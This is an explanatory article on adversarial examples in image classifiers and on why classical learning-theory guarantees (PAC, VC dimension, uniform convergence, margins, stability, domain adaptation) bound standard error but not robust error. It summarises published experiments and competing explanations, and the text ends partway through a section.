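# Adversarial examples and learning theory: why standard guarantees missed the fragility of image classifiers, and what later theory explained

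## What is an adversarial example, and what does a generalization guarantee promise?

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier that was right about the original gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a picture of a panda that a neural network identifies correctly. After someone changes the pixel values by tiny amounts, the network gives a wrong answer, although the two pictures look identical to a person. Such examples became widely known in 2013, when researchers found them in image classifiers that did very well on ordinary test images.

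Learning theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science, studies when a rule learned from examples will work on new cases. By 2013, researchers had spent about four decades proving theorems about accuracy on new data. The discovery of adversarial examples didn't contradict these theorems, but none of them had predicted it. The definitions below show what the theorems bound and what an adversary can exploit.

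### Classifiers, data and standard error

A computer stores an image as a list of d numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, and we can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A classifier is a function f that takes such a point x and returns a label. Most of the theory deals with two labels, 0 and 1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example in which the label is 1 if a scan shows a certain abnormality and 0 if it does not.

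A learning algorithm receives m training examples, each an input x with its label y, and outputs a classifier. Its developers then test it on examples not used in training. The theory assumes that all of these pairs are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution, which the learner does not know. This is the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. The distribution can take any form, but training and test data must come from the same one. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, acknowledges that this is sometimes unreasonable to assume in practice.

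The standard error of f is the probability that f mislabels a fresh draw, and the standard accuracy is one minus that. Computing this error exactly requires knowing the distribution, but a test set gives a good estimate. Hoeffding's inequality is the usual tool for bounding how far off the estimate is (Zhao 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). For a classifier fixed in advance, the error measured on m examples differs from the standard error by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With 10,000 test images, the chance of being off by two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand.

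The error on the training data is less trustworthy because the algorithm chose f after seeing those examples, and f may fit them by luck. A generalization guarantee is a theorem that bounds the gap between training error and standard error despite this. The classical proof shows that the gap is small simultaneously for every classifier the algorithm could have chosen, and the bound becomes looser as that set of classifiers becomes richer.

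### PAC learning, ERM and the VC dimension

Leslie Valiant put the question into its standard form in 1984, in a framework now called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The framework starts with a class of classifiers, such as all neural networks of one architecture, and assumes that some member of the class labels everything correctly. An algorithm PAC-learns the class if, for every target error ε and allowed failure probability δ, there is a number m of training examples that is enough for it to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier with standard error at most ε. The same m must work for every distribution. Gourdeau explains that "probably" allows for an unlucky training sample that misrepresents the distribution, and "approximately" allows for a few remaining errors. The sample complexity is the smallest m with which any algorithm can do this. If no member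 of the class is perfect, the goal is instead a standard error at most ε above that of the best member.

The obvious learner picks the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Zhao gives a short argument for why ERM works when the class has a finite number N of classifiers and one of them is perfect. In that case, ERM returns a classifier with no training mistakes. A bad classifier, one with standard error above ε, makes no mistakes on m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm). The probability that any bad classifier makes no mistakes on them is therefore at most N·exp(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ gives m = (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. With a million classifiers and ε = δ = 0.01, about 1,840 examples are enough.

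If no classifier in the class is perfect, a single mistake no longer rules a classifier out, so the learner has to compare error rates. Hoeffding's inequality then replaces the survival argument, and the formula for the required number of examples has ε² in the denominator. For the same million classifiers, it takes about 95,600 examples to bring every classifier's training error within one percentage point of its standard error, again with 99% confidence.

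Most classes of interest are infinite. Half-planes are an example, where each classifier gives label 1 to everything on one side of a straight line in the plane. There are infinitely many lines, but many of them produce the same labels on any particular finite set of points, and the number of different labelings is what matters. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension v, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

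For half-planes, v = 3. A line can produce all eight labelings of three points at the corners of a triangle, but for any four points, at least one labeling is impossible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can give the inner point one label and the corners the other. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line can give one pair of opposite corners label 1 and the other pair label 0. If three or more of the points lie on one line, no half-plane can give a middle point a different label from its two neighbours. In d dimensions, the corresponding class, which splits the space with a flat surface, has v = d + 1. In general, v need not match the number of adjustable parameters. Zhao gives the example of classifiers on the line that output the sign of sin(ax), which have one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can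 match any labeling of suitably chosen points.

A finite v keeps the number of labelings small. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with v = 3 can label 100 points in at most 166,751 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible ways. An infinite class with finite v therefore behaves like a finite class on a finite sample, and the counting argument above applies to it with some extra work.

The classical result, up to constant factors, is that the number of examples needed is

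- (v + log(1/δ))/ε, if some member of the class is perfect;
- (v + log(1/δ))/ε², if not.

ERM achieves the rate with ε² as it stands. With a perfect member, according to the history that Ben-David and colleagues give, ERM can need slightly more than the formula, with v·log(1/ε) in place of v. The same is true in general of every proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of the class it learns. An improper learner may output something else, and this freedom turned out to be enough to remove the extra logarithm. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved it with an algorithm that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. (A majority vote of three half-planes need not itself be a half-plane, so such a learner is improper.)

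No algorithm can do much better. The lower bounds that Hanneke collects imply that every learner of half-planes needs at least 456 examples to guarantee 1% error with 99% confidence. For flat separating surfaces on the 224-by-224 colour images, where v = 150,529, the minimum is 470,400. These are worst-case numbers because the guarantee must hold for every distribution, and some distributions may require far fewer examples.

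### Robust error and robust training

The perturbation set U(x) is the set of changed versions of x that the adversary may choose from. For images, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives the usual choice, which is all images in which no pixel value differs from that of x by more than a small radius ρ. This is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this set and leaves better notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

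The robust error is the share of fresh inputs for which the classifier mislabels at least one member of the perturbation set. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

| | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Error on fresh data | Pr( f(x) ≠ y ) | Pr( there exists z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y ) |
| Error on training data | share of examples with f(x) ≠ y | share of examples for which there exists z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y |
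| Learner that minimizes the training error | ERM | robust ERM |

The only difference is the phrase "there exists z in U(x)", which is inside the probability. The input x and its label are therefore still drawn at random first, and the adversary, who knows f, then searches U(x) for a point where f fails. Since U(x) contains x, the robust error is never smaller than the standard error, and the two are equal when ρ = 0.

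Robust ERM chooses the classifier in the class that makes the fewest training mistakes when the adversary may replace each example with its worst permitted perturbation. It is an idealization, because nobody knows how to find the worst perturbation reliably for a large network. The definition does not imply that robust ERM succeeds as a learner in the way ERM does. Researchers settled the sample complexity of robust learning only in 2026.

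Adversarial training is the practical approximation. An attack algorithm searches the perturbation set of each training image for a version that the network handles badly, and the training procedure adjusts the network to do better on that version. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum, in which the attack maximizes the network's loss, a numerical score for how wrong its output is, and training minimizes that maximum loss.

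The same difficulty affects measurement, because an attack can miss a bad z in U(x) even when one exists. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower the measured value.

### An example in one dimension

Suppose each input is a single number (d = 1) drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The true label is 1 for inputs of at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A learner has produced a classifier f that gives the correct label except on 50 intervals, each 0.0002 wide, centred at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99. The total length of these intervals is 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01, so the standard error of f is 1%.

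The function f meets the PAC criterion with ε = 0.01. It switches label 101 times from left to right, so it belongs to the class of all functions on the line with at most 101 switches. This class has v = 102. The guarantee applies because v is finite and the class contains the true threshold, which makes no errors.

Now suppose an adversary can move any input by up to ρ = 0.01. The centres of the bad intervals are 0.02 apart, so every input is within 0.01 of one. For example, f correctly labels x = 0.703 as 1, but if the adversary adds 0.007, the input becomes 0.71 and f returns 0. The adversary can do the same to every other input, so the robust error is 100%. The average shift needed is only about 0.005.

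Random noise would not have revealed this weakness. If we shift an input by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction, then except near the two ends of the range, it lands in a bad interval with probability 0.0002/0.02, which is again 1%. But someone who knows where the bad intervals are can easily shift an input into one.

The same total length of error could be cut into 5,000 evenly spaced pieces instead of 50. The standard error would still be 1%, but the largest shift the adversary needs would fall to 0.0001. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (Shalizi, 2014) describes a reading group discussion from November 2014 in which Martin Azizyan went further. He pointed out that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of inputs, one with members arbitrarily close to every point, without any effect on its average error. Shalizi agreed, but suggested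 it would be hard to prove that real image classifiers are like that.

The formula for robust error in the table compares f(z) with y, the label of the original input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) discusses this definition alongside two others from the literature, which compare f(z) with the true label of z itself or with f(x), the classifier's own answer on the original input. All three give 100% for the f above, but they don't all agree for a perfect classifier. Comparing f(z) with the true label of z gives a robust error of zero, since a perfect classifier is right on every input. Comparing it with y gives 2%, because the adversary can push the 2% of inputs that lie within 0.01 of the threshold across it, and the classifier correctly changes its answer.

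For photographs and a small ρ, the distinction hardly matters, because a change too small to see does not alter what the photograph shows. It matters more as ρ grows. Gourdeau points to the extreme case in which the adversary may move an input anywhere. With fixed labels, the best classifier is then one that gives every input the same answer. If the classifier's answer is instead compared with the true label of z, the best classifier is still the one that labels every input correctly. Most work on robust learning uses fixed labels.

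## What did the researchers of 2013 find, and how was it first explained?

In December 2013, researchers at Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook published *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which described two odd properties. The first concerned what individual units inside a network represent, which has little bearing on errors. The second, which became famous, concerned how networks respond to small changes in a picture. Much work on image recognition had assumed that a good classifier gives nearly the same output for nearly the same picture. The paper showed that this was false for every network the researchers tried, and called the slightly altered pictures that networks misclassified "adversarial examples".

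### Searching for the smallest change

The search starts with an image x that the network f labels correctly and a wrong label l. The aim is to find the shortest change r for which f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays within the allowed range of 0 to 1. Length means Euclidean length ‖r‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so Szegedy and colleagues solved an easier problem. They looked for the r that minimizes

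c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

The loss is low when the network is confident in the wrong label l, and the other term, weighted by the constant c, penalizes large changes to the image. If c is too large, the best choice is to leave the image alone, and if it is too small, the change is larger than it needs to be. The researchers therefore tried different values of c to find a small change that still produced the label l.

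This is much like training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to lower the loss on the right label. Here the weights stay fixed, and the algorithm adjusts the image instead to lower the loss on a wrong label. Both use the gradient, a list of slopes that gives the effect of a small adjustment to each number. The attacker needs to know the network's weights to compute the gradient. Since the search is approximate, even shorter changes may exist.

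### Tiny crafted changes and heavy random noise

The best-known result concerns AlexNet, a 2012 network that was one of the first big successes of deep learning in image recognition. The paper shows photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly next to altered versions that look the same, all of which it labelled "ostrich". Over 64 randomly chosen examples, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Szegedy and colleagues also attacked a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. A car detector built on top of it no longer recognized the altered cars.

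The researchers ran more systematic tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels (d = 784). One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 200 units, had a standard error of 1.54%. Crafted changes with an average distortion of 0.065 made it mislabel every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a larger distortion, caused no errors on those images, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 4.3%. Even with noise of 1, which makes the digits hard for a person to read, accuracy was still 51%.

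Linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, were fooled too. A stronger penalty on large weights made them harder to fool but much less accurate. With the strongest penalty in the paper, the distortion needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.14, while their error rate on unaltered images rose from 7.4% to 20%.

### The split-data test

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether these errors were accidents of training. A network has many weights and is trained on a limited sample, so it may fit quirks of that sample that would differ in another. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second. Then they altered the test images to fool one network and showed them to the others.

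| Test images | Errors, first-half network | Errors, larger first-half network | Errors, second-half network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Crafted for the first-half network, distortion about 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Crafted for the first-half network, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Crafted for the second-half network, amplified to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
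| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The 5.9% is modest, but the search stops at about the point where the first network changes its answer, so a second network whose boundary lies slightly further away will still be right. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the second-half network got 43% of the images wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The two networks were trained on separate images, so much of the weakness must come from something they share, such as the data distribution or the training method.

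This tendency of adversarial examples to fool models they weren't made for is called transfer. The paper's other transfer figures need to be compared with each model's error on unaltered images. For instance, the most heavily penalized linear classifier mislabelled 21.1% of the training images when they were altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. It already mislabelled 21.2% of them unaltered, so the changes didn't raise its error. The split-data test is better evidence of transfer because all three networks started from an error of about 2%.

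### Rare but everywhere

Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that performs well on new images could be confused by images that look just like ordinary ones. They tentatively suggested that the misclassified images are extremely improbable, so a test set hardly ever contains one, yet dense, so there is one near virtually every test image. They compared these images to the rational numbers. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, however close, but a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has probability zero of being rational.

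Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. Like the function with 50 narrow bad intervals in the previous section, it is almost never wrong but has an error close to every input.

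The analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange function, and it can't be literally true of a neural network. The network's scores vary continuously with the pixels, so if a wrong label scores highest by any margin at one point, it also scores highest throughout some small ball around that point. But every ball around a rational number also contains irrational numbers. Szegedy and colleagues offered the idea only as a possibility and said they did not have a deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

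### How far can a network stretch a change?

The 2013 paper also contains a calculation of how much a network can amplify a change to its input. A typical layer of AlexNet multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds constants, and replaces negative numbers with zero. The last two steps never move two inputs further apart. A layer can therefore lengthen a change by at most the largest factor by which W stretches any direction. If layer k has output φₖ(x) and this factor is Lₖ, then

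‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ·‖r‖.

Such a number is known as a Lipschitz bound. For the whole network, the product of the layers' bounds is a Lipschitz bound too.

For AlexNet's eight layers, Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product, about 790,000, is an upper bound on how much the whole network can amplify a change to its input, so a change of length 0.001 could grow to a length of at most 790. The researchers point out that a large bound doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one would guarantee that they don't.

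The product is exact only if the direction that the first layer stretches most comes out as the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on through the network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, explain that these directions tend not to line up. They trained a ten-layer network with two inputs, few enough to search on a fine grid. The product of its layer bounds was 19,248, while the largest stretch on the grid was 17.1. Such a search is not possible for large networks. They also proved that computing the largest stretch exactly is NP-hard even with two layers, so probably no efficient method always works.

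Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the gap on the five convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. The product of the bounds was 2,510, while the largest stretch they found for very small changes to 500 real photographs was 1.44. They also compared a million pairs of different photographs, and the distance between the outputs was never more than 0.0073 times the distance between the inputs. Relative to its size, a well-chosen tiny change can therefore move the output about 200 times as far as swapping one photograph for another. This ratio is a better measure of the weakness than the 790,000, because the weakness depends on how far a small change moves the output compared with the distance between the outputs for different images.

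### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. The first guesses had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Goodfellow and Szegedy had also worked on the 2013 paper.

Their argument begins with a linear classifier. It computes a score

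s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

and returns label 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the score is positive and an adversary wants to lower it, but may change each pixel by at most ρ. Changing pixel i by ηᵢ changes the score by wᵢηᵢ, so the best choice is to lower the pixel by ρ where its weight is positive and raise it by ρ where its weight is negative. Each pixel then lowers the score by ρ|wᵢ|, and the total drop is

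ρ·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

No permitted change can produce a larger drop. If the average absolute weight is a, the drop equals ρ·a·d, so for fixed ρ and a it grows in proportion to d, the number of pixels.

Suppose an MNIST image has d = 784 pixels and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. With ρ = 0.1, each pixel moves the score by only 0.005, but together they move it by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. If the original score is 2, the standard formula for turning a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), gives the correct label a probability of 88%. After the change, the score is −1.92, and the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 87%.

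If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. The crafted change is therefore √784 = 28 times as effective as noise of the same size. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is 388. At least for linear classifiers, this explains the contrast observed in 2013 between the effects of heavy noise and tiny crafted changes.

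Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. If a network is roughly linear near an image, its gradient there acts like the weights of a linear classifier. This gives a simple attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then moves every pixel by ρ in the direction that raises the loss. The result is exactly the worst permitted change for the two-label linear classifier above, but for a deep network it is a guess based on the slope at a single point.

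The guess worked well, as the main results in the paper show.

| Classifier | Data | ρ | Error on altered images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression (linear, ten labels) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (deep) | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network (deep) | CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

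The logistic regression had misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits. A change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see, but people can still read the digits easily. On larger photographs, a much smaller change can cause an error. GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, labelled one picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change of 0.007 per pixel.

A fast attack also made adversarial training practical. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a small network on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial examples, which brought its standard error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained with only a weight penalty. But each adversarial example required a slow search. With the fast method, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new ones throughout training, and the maxout network's error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.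 Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. The 17.9% was measured under a one-step attack, so the true robust error may be much higher.

### Does linearity explain transfer?

The linear explanation also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, then adversarial examples fill broad regions. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a network's errors along the attack direction formed continuous stretches rather than isolated pockets, which counts against the comparison with the rational numbers. Two networks that learn the same task from different samples should end up with similar weights, because learning algorithms generalize, so the same direction should harm both.

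To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models. On examples that both the maxout network and softmax regression got wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to certain stored patterns and is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. Guessing among the nine wrong digits would match about 11% of the time. The higher agreement with softmax regression, a linear model, fits the hypothesis. But the RBF figure is also far above chance, which suggests that part of the agreement comes from the digits themselves. The researchers accepted that linearity does not explain all the mistakes that transfer.

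They also tried averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks, in case each network's errors were its own and would cancel out. The group still misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool the whole group, and 87.9% of images altered to fool just one member.

### What later work disputed

Tanay and Griffin argued that more pixels don't by themselves make a classifier more vulnerable. As the number of pixels grows, the change in the score grows, but the score itself grows in proportion, as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both had a test error of 2.7%. The changes needed to fool them on 99% of the test digits had Euclidean lengths of 4.6 and 31, but both were about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square) and looked much the same to a person. The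 enlarged images had 50 times as many pixels but, apart from some added noise, no new detail. The experiment therefore shows that pixel count alone isn't the cause, but it doesn't test images with more detail.

They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In each image the left half is random noise and the right half is all black or all white. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the pixels on the right about equally. Moving an image from the black class to the boundary requires turning its whole right half grey, and a person would also find the result ambiguous. So linearity alone doesn't make a classifier fragile, and whether a linear classifier is fragile depends on the weights it learns.

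Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is boundary tilting. Suppose the real images lie close to a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. Accuracy depends on where the classifier's boundary crosses this sheet, and hardly at all on the angle. But a boundary that crosses at a shallow angle stays close to the sheet for a long way, so a short step off the sheet is enough to reach the boundary. In one of their calculations, the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classifier's label for only 0.2% of the data, but it reduces the distance from a typical input to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

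They attributed the tilt to overfitting. When they trained linear classifiers on the 3s and 7s with less and less regularization (a penalty that discourages fitting every training example), the boundary tilted further and smaller changes were enough to cross it. They suggested that something similar happens in deep networks, but did not show it. The split-data test is hard to reconcile with this idea, because a boundary that fits the quirks of one sample should not share its weak directions with a boundary learned from another. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) takes up the tilting picture and adds the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt, but does not settle what causes it.

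*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested linearity more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a way to find every region that a straight line passes through. If the linear explanation held exactly, an image and its fast-gradient-sign version would lie in the same region. The line between them crossed many regions, and for a normally trained MNIST network it typically crossed about 36% more than a line of equal length in a random direction. Along the way, the gradient differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, so the more robust networks were the more linear ones. This is hard to reconcile with the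 claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear. The one-step attack still works because it only needs the initial slope to point in a harmful direction.

The cause is still in dispute. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the origins of adversarial examples mysterious and list linearity and tilting among several rival accounts. They propose an explanation based on the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". For a standard network on CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, they estimate that this set extends in about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. A set that fills so much of the space passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, as the proposal predicts.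 This is a correlation, and it does not explain why ordinary training produces such large sets.

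## Why did the standard guarantees say nothing about it?

A network can generalize well and still have adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the two seem contradictory, but the figures for one of their own networks show why they are not.

### Two true statements about one network

The first network in the split-data test has two hidden layers of 100 units and 89,610 parameters. After training on 30,000 MNIST digits, it made no mistakes on those digits and got 2% of the 10,000 test digits wrong.

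Hoeffding's inequality turns this 2% into a statement about fresh digits. Setting 2·exp(−2mε²) equal to 0.05 with m = 10,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) = 0.0136. With 95% confidence, the standard error is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of 2%, or between 0.6% and 3.4%. (The inequality takes no account of how small the measured error is. The usual approximation for a proportion narrows the range to about 1.7% to 2.3%.)

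The same network got every test digit wrong when crafted changes were rescaled to a distortion of 0.1, which leaves the digits easy to read. Its robust error on the test set is therefore 100% against an adversary allowed distortions up to 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality applies to robust error as well as ordinary error, because an adversary either can or cannot succeed on each digit. With 95% confidence, the robust error on fresh digits is at least 98.6%.

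So the same inequality and the same 10,000 digits give a standard error of about 2% and a robust error of nearly 100%.

The inequality assumes that nobody used the test digits to choose the network. By 2013, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same MNIST test set for almost twenty years, so the low error rates might have come from choosing classifiers that happened to suit those digits. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed how the dataset was made and recovered 50,000 test digits that had never been distributed. Error rates on these digits differed slightly from those on the original test set, but the ranking of classifiers stayed broadly reliable. The classifiers were therefore accurate on ordinary MNIST digits despite being vulnerable to adversarial examples.

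### Rare errors can be close to every input

Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The standard error is the probability that a fresh input falls inside E. The robust error is the probability that a fresh input falls within a small radius ρ of E. A generalization guarantee limits the probability of E but not how widely E is scattered.

The one-dimensional example with 50 bad intervals extends to images, for any two-label classifier and any distribution in which each single image has probability zero. We lay a grid over the space of images, fine enough that every image is within ρ/2 of a grid point. We then place two tiny balls close to each grid point and change the classifier to answer 0 everywhere in one ball and 1 everywhere in the other. Every image now has both answers within ρ of it, so the robust error is 100%. Since the grid has finitely many points, we can shrink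 the balls until their total probability is below one in a million. The standard error then changes by less than one in a million, and a test set of 10,000 images has less than a 1% chance of containing any image from a ball.

A theorem therefore cannot bound the robust error using the standard error alone. It also needs an assumption that rules out such classifiers, for example a limit on how fast a classifier's scores can change with the input.

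An urn example in Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) shows the same gap. The urn holds marbles of S types, and the goal is to draw a random sample that includes the types of all but 1% of the marbles. By Valiant's formula, 2·100·(S + ln 100) draws are enough to succeed with probability above 99%. For 1,000 types, that is about 201,000 draws. Now suppose one type makes up 99.5% of the marbles and the other 999 types share the rest equally. The sample will miss about 365 types on average, but it would meet the target even if it missed all 999, because together they make up only 0.5% of the marbles. The missed types rarely matter if the next marble is also drawn at random, but someone who can choose the marble can pick one of them.

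### Uniform convergence and margins

The name "uniform convergence" suggests protection against the worst case. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, write the quantity that this theory bounds as

Pr( max over f of |training error of f − standard error of f| > ε ).

The formula takes the maximum over the classifiers in the class, but both errors inside it are averages over inputs. An adversary needs only one misclassified input near x, and the formula has no maximum over inputs to account for that case.

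For the MNIST network above, the VC bound probably guaranteed nothing, even about standard error. If the VC dimension v is close to the number of weights, v/m is about 3, and a bound on the error is useless unless it is below 1. The evidence for the 2% figure came from the test set.

Margin bounds can be more relevant, because a margin is a distance from the classifier's boundary. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) describes one version in which the classifier must give the same answer everywhere within a distance γ of each training example. Such a classifier has no adversarial examples within γ of any training image that it labels correctly. But the best-known margin bounds use a different kind of distance.

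A support vector machine (SVM), the standard large-margin method, converts each input into a list of features and separates the labels with a flat surface in feature space, where its margin is measured. With a common conversion, the Gaussian kernel of width σ, two inputs at distance r have features at distance √(2 − 2·exp(−r²/2σ²)), which never exceeds √2. If σ = 0.5, changing an MNIST digit by a distance of 1, or 0.036 per pixel if spread evenly, moves its features by 93% of that maximum. A wide margin in feature space can therefore correspond to a very small distance in pixels.

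For neural networks, the classical bounds compare the network's output with the size of its weights. Peter Bartlett showed in 1998, in a result Xu and Mannor mention, that the size of the weights matters more for generalization than the number of hidden units. A Lipschitz bound L converts a lead in the output scores into a distance in pixel values. If the right label leads by g, no change shorter than g/(√2·L) can alter the answer. With g = 10 and the bound of 790,000 that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet, this length is about 0.000009. A one-step change to one colour value of one pixel, on the 0 to 255 scale, has length 0.004, over 400 times as much.

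### Stability, malicious noise and shifted distributions

Bousquet and Elisseeff borrow from sensitivity analysis, which studies how much a change in a system's input can change its output. Their system is the learning algorithm, which takes a training set as input and outputs a classifier. An algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one training example changes the loss by at most β at every possible input to the classifier.

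"Every possible input" includes all adversarial images, but the definition only compares two classifiers on the same image. It doesn't limit how much one classifier's answers can differ between two images, which is what an adversary exploits. For example, an algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns the function with 50 bad intervals has β = 0, the best possible value, because removing a training example changes nothing. Its robust error is still 100%.

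Learning theory had also considered an explicit adversary. In Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, an adversary has a fixed probability of supplying each training example the learner requests. It has unlimited computing power and knows the correct classifier, the distributions and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li had in mind problems such as a faulty teacher or unreliable transmission equipment. They still measure the final error on clean examples from the original distributions, so the adversary can corrupt only the training data. In the 2013 experiments, the training data were clean and the attacker altered the images after training.

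Domain adaptation is the theory of classifiers that face a different distribution after training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that a company trains on one group's email and then uses for a new person. If S is the training distribution and T the new one, their bound, leaving out a term for sampling error, is

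error on T ≤ error on S + D + λ.

Two classifiers in the class may disagree more often on S than on T, or the reverse. D is the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error on S and T that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

Let S be the ordinary digits and T the digits altered to fool the network f. Suppose the class also contains a classifier g that labels both sets correctly, so λ = 0. Then f and g disagree on 2% of S and 100% of T, so D is at least 0.98. The theorem's bound on the error on T is therefore at least 2% + 98% = 100%, which is true but useless. If the class has no such g, the three terms still add up to at least 100%, because the theorem is correct and f is wrong on all of T.

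The bound can be useful for the spam filter because the new person's email was not written to exploit it, and D may be small. Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate D from unlabelled samples of the new email. But an adversary chooses T after studying f, has no reason to keep D small, and need not provide samples in advance.

### From robustness to generalization, but not back

The title of Xu and Mannor's paper comes closest to the missing result. They call a learning algorithm robust if we can divide the set of possible examples into K cells, fixed in advance, so that any new example in the same cell as a training example has nearly the same loss. If the losses differ by at most τ and always lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between training error and standard error is at most

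τ + √( (2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(1/δ)) / m ).

The first term covers differences within a cell. The second covers the chance that the training sample has too many examples from some cells and too few from others.

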